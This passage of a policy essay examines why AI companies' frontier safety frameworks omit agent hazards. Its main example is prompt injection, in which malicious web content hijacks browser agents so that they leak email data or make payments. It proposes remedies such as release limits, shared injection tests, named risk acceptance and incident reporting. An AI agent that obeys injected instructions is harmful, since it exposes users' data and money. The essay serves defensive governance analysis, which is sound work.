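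The usual answer is that such losses are visible, often reversible and already covered by ordinary law. This is largely true of purchases, and the developer can see complaints rise long before the total loss becomes serious. The critique of OpenAI's framework similarly argues that when a company runs a model on its own servers, small cases of misuse will probably come to light before large ones, and the company can then withdraw the model.

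Data theft doesn't follow this pattern. Victims may not notice it, and a mass attack can reach everyone at once, with no smaller case beforehand as a warning.

Ordinary law also depends on somebody bringing a claim against the right company. A regulator or a class action can combine thousands of $30 losses, but someone first has to spot the pattern, and the developer holds most of the records. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for an agent's security among the developer, the company that deploys it, the suppliers of tools and harnesses, outside parties such as merchants, and the user. This division is sensible, but after a loss each party can blame the other four. Zhang and colleagues find no settled answer on who is liable when an agent causes harm through a chain of tools.

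### What buyers can find out

Buyers might avoid unsafe agents without a regulator's help if they could compare products, but much of the safety information they would need is hard to find. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents on 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Perplexity's Comet. They looked for 45 items about each agent, such as who makes it, when it asks for approval and how its developer tested it. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

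The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter responded, and four offered substantive comments. A company with good unpublished tests could easily have mentioned them, although some may have ignored the email.

The index measures documentation, so a blank entry doesn't show that an agent is dangerous. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests, and they left out features of the underlying models. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose system cards contain some prompt injection results. The index also stops at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal since then.

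The best argument against compulsory disclosure is that those two companies already publish detailed results voluntarily, and a legal duty might lead them to publish blander documents that lawyers have checked for admissions. But their openness helps only their own customers. Their tests differ, so a small firm choosing an agent to handle invoices can't rank the two, and it may prefer a third supplier that publishes nothing and so has no bad results to explain.

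### The case for a narrow framework

Some people who want stricter frameworks also want them to stay short. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody had yet thought of. The critique of version 2 welcomes the category's removal, arguing that it never made sense and that OpenAI ignored it. Agent hazards could be ignored in the same way if a company added them to a document written with pathogens in mind. Reviewing them would also take some of the safety committee's time.

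A separate standard would avoid both problems, and Khoo and colleagues have drafted something close to one for organisations that build agents. Under their draft, the team building an agent lists what could go wrong with it and scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood. The organisation decides in advance which scores require action. After adding controls, the team assesses the remaining risk and must do more if it is still unacceptable. A central governance team can check the team's forms.

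In the worked example, an agent that researches topics on the web could follow instructions on a malicious site. This risk scores four for impact and five for likelihood, and the fictional company acts on any risk that scores at least three for impact and four for likelihood. Only ten of the 38 risks that apply to this agent meet that threshold. The team addresses those ten with 17 controls, which takes far less work than a biological threat assessment.

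Under such a standard, people outside the product team would set a limit and provide a second review. This wouldn't close the gap by itself, because each organisation chooses its own limit based on how much risk it will accept and doesn't have to tell anyone the result.

A company could also cover all these risks in one framework and vary the level of review. NVIDIA does this with five risk levels, according to a summary by Bengio and colleagues. At the lowest two, engineering teams document the evaluation results. The fourth requires a business unit leader's approval, and only the fifth goes to an independent committee. The worry about focus is a good reason not to send every shopping error to the top committee, but it doesn't justify leaving those errors unreviewed.

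Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for violating its own frontier framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Promises about agent hazards might fall outside that rule if they are in a separate agent standard. The fine also gives companies a reason to keep new promises out of their frameworks.

### Two assessments of frameworks

The case for moving agent hazards into frameworks depends on how good the frameworks are. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, compared twelve of them with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored the frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Firm commitments scored higher than vague ones. Two researchers divided the initial scoring,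 and two others checked that they had treated the companies consistently.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Low scores were likely because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard for a young industry. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that the demanding standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

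Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on commitments to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. But companies that left prompt injection out of their frameworks knew it existed, since it was named in 2022 and OpenAI has written about it at length, so these scores don't explain the absence of agent hazards. A more relevant criterion is whether a company explains its exclusions, on which only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10%.

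SaferAI's researchers also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Some commitments had weakened. xAI wrote in February 2025 about what it "would" do, but by August it had changed this to "may". All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate in terms that an outsider could verify. Customers would gain little if a developer promised only that it may consider delaying an agent that leaks too much.

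Frameworks did much better on setting out a procedure for deciding whether a model goes ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Agent hazards mostly lack such a procedure, and it is probably the most useful part of a framework to copy.

The scores provide little direct evidence about agents. The researchers read only the frameworks, not the system cards where developers report most of their prompt injection results. They also assessed whether a commitment existed, not whether it worked, and they used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. They expected frameworks to cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research, so a framework could score well without mentioning risks to users' email.

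Bengio and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion in a broader review, though they criticise the frameworks' selective scope over surveillance and intimate imagery, not agents. They also report that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and audits aren't standardised. A developer therefore largely approves its own residual risk, even for biological weapons.

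Both works give good reason to doubt that frameworks are strict. But neither counted leaks or mistaken orders, or compared a hazard inside a framework with a similar one outside it, so they can't establish that the split leaves people who use agents worse off.

### Five remedies for one browser agent

The split leaves a governance gap, although some rules do apply. Nobody outside the product team has to decide before release how much data theft is acceptable, and nobody has to publish a count of the smaller failures afterwards. Both problems also apply to wrong purchases by agents, though less is at stake.

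Take a hypothetical browser agent with two million users. It reads their email, browses the web and pays with a saved card. In the company's tests, the current version follows 1.5% of injected instructions. A new version completes more tasks but follows 3%. If one user in 10,000 meets an injection each month, the expected number of hijacked accounts is:

Current version: 2,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.015 = 3 a month

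New version: 2,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.03 = 6 a month

At present the product team could release the new version tomorrow. Five remedies would change that in different ways.

| Remedy | What it would change | Main cost | Does it cover wrong purchases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release limits tied to permissions | A bad score would keep the agent away from mail and money | Some features arrive late | Yes, through spending limits |
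| A common injection test | Buyers could compare products | Testers have to keep inventing attacks | No |
| Named acceptance of residual risk | An executive would have to justify the launch | A little senior time | Yes |
| Incident reporting below the catastrophic level | Outsiders would learn about real harm | Monitoring and legal exposure | Yes |
| Outside testing | Developers would no longer mark their own work | Delay, and access for testers | Only if testers look for them |

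A company or regulator could set release limits based on how often an agent follows prompt injections. With illustrative thresholds, any agent could browse without the user's logins, but it could open a mailbox only if it follows fewer than 2% of injections, and pay without confirmation only if it follows fewer than 0.5%. Under these limits, the new version could launch as a browser but not as a mail assistant, and users would have to look up their own travel dates for a few weeks. The current version could keep reading mail but would have to ask before every payment.

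The Frontier Model Forum discusses a finer-grained version in which an agent receives each permission only for the task that needs it and loses it immediately after. This would suit occasional tasks, such as buying a train ticket twice a year, but would annoy someone who wants the agent to update a calendar from the inbox every morning. Recurring jobs like this are a large part of what makes agents useful.

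A release limit also needs a large enough test. In 129 attempts, success rates of 1.5% and 3% would produce about two and four successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2,000 attempts, they would produce about 30 and 60, a difference unlikely to be due to chance unless many of the attacks were near copies of each other.

A 2% limit would need a common test, because if each company wrote its own, the easiest way to meet the limit would be to use weaker attacks. Developers seem to accept that better testing is needed. In its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), a letter to the US government's AI standards centre, the Frontier Model Forum asks for repeatable ways to measure resistance to prompt injection and for adversarial testing in highly realistic production environments. Such testing would come closer to what customers use than a test of a bare model.

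*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents one adaptive method from a study of 14 models, so a shared test looks feasible. It might show that a rival to the browser agent follows only 1% of the same attacks. The test would become less useful as developers trained on the published examples, and somebody would have to pay for new ones. It would also miss the agent's own mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum wants separate benchmarks for how reliably agents perform sensitive tasks when not under attack.

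**Named acceptance.** Before the new version is released, an executive from outside the product team could sign a short public statement giving the expected number of hijacked accounts (six a month), the company's reasons for considering that acceptable and a date for reviewing the decision. This would cost almost nothing. It wouldn't make the agent safer by itself, and a careless executive could sign without scrutinizing the decision. But the company would have to estimate how often its users encounter prompt injections, and an executive would find it awkward to accept twice as many victims as last month without a good reason.

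Suppose a developer has to report any weakness that affects 50 accounts, and attackers use one weakness against six accounts a month. The total reaches 54 in the ninth month, but the developer never has to report it if the rule counts each attack separately. Reporting rules for small harms should therefore add up, over a long period, all the harms that share a cause. They could treat purchases the same way, for instance by adding up refunds for one recurring error.

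The critique of OpenAI's framework calls for the company to share its record of security incidents, and OpenAI's voluntary scheme for misaligned behaviour, introduced in September 2026, is a partial precedent. A drawback of a compulsory scheme is that a company that monitors its agent closely will find more to report than one that doesn't. Close monitoring also means examining more of what users do, and the Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that respects users' privacy as an unsolved problem.

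Independent researchers already test agents after they are released. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, July 2026) reports that researchers tested seven popular AI browsers and found four open to attacks that trick the agent into handing over personal data. Compulsory testing would move some of this work before launch, when finding a flaw can still protect the first users.

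OpenAI's framework lets the company decide whether a deployment warrants outside evaluation. In an earlier version, OpenAI promised independent audits of its scorecards, but according to the critique, it ignored that promise. Testing every weekly update to the browser agent would be slow and expensive, and each result would soon be out of date. It would make more sense to bring in outside evaluators when the agent gains a permission, such as access to the saved card, or when its score gets worse.

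The company could introduce named acceptance and a public count of incidents now, since neither depends on a new test. Release limits would do more to prevent theft, but customers couldn't compare them between companies until developers agreed on how to measure an attack. Until then, the company could cap the agent's spending and restrict whom it may email, which would reduce the damage from all six hijackings, including any that nobody notices.
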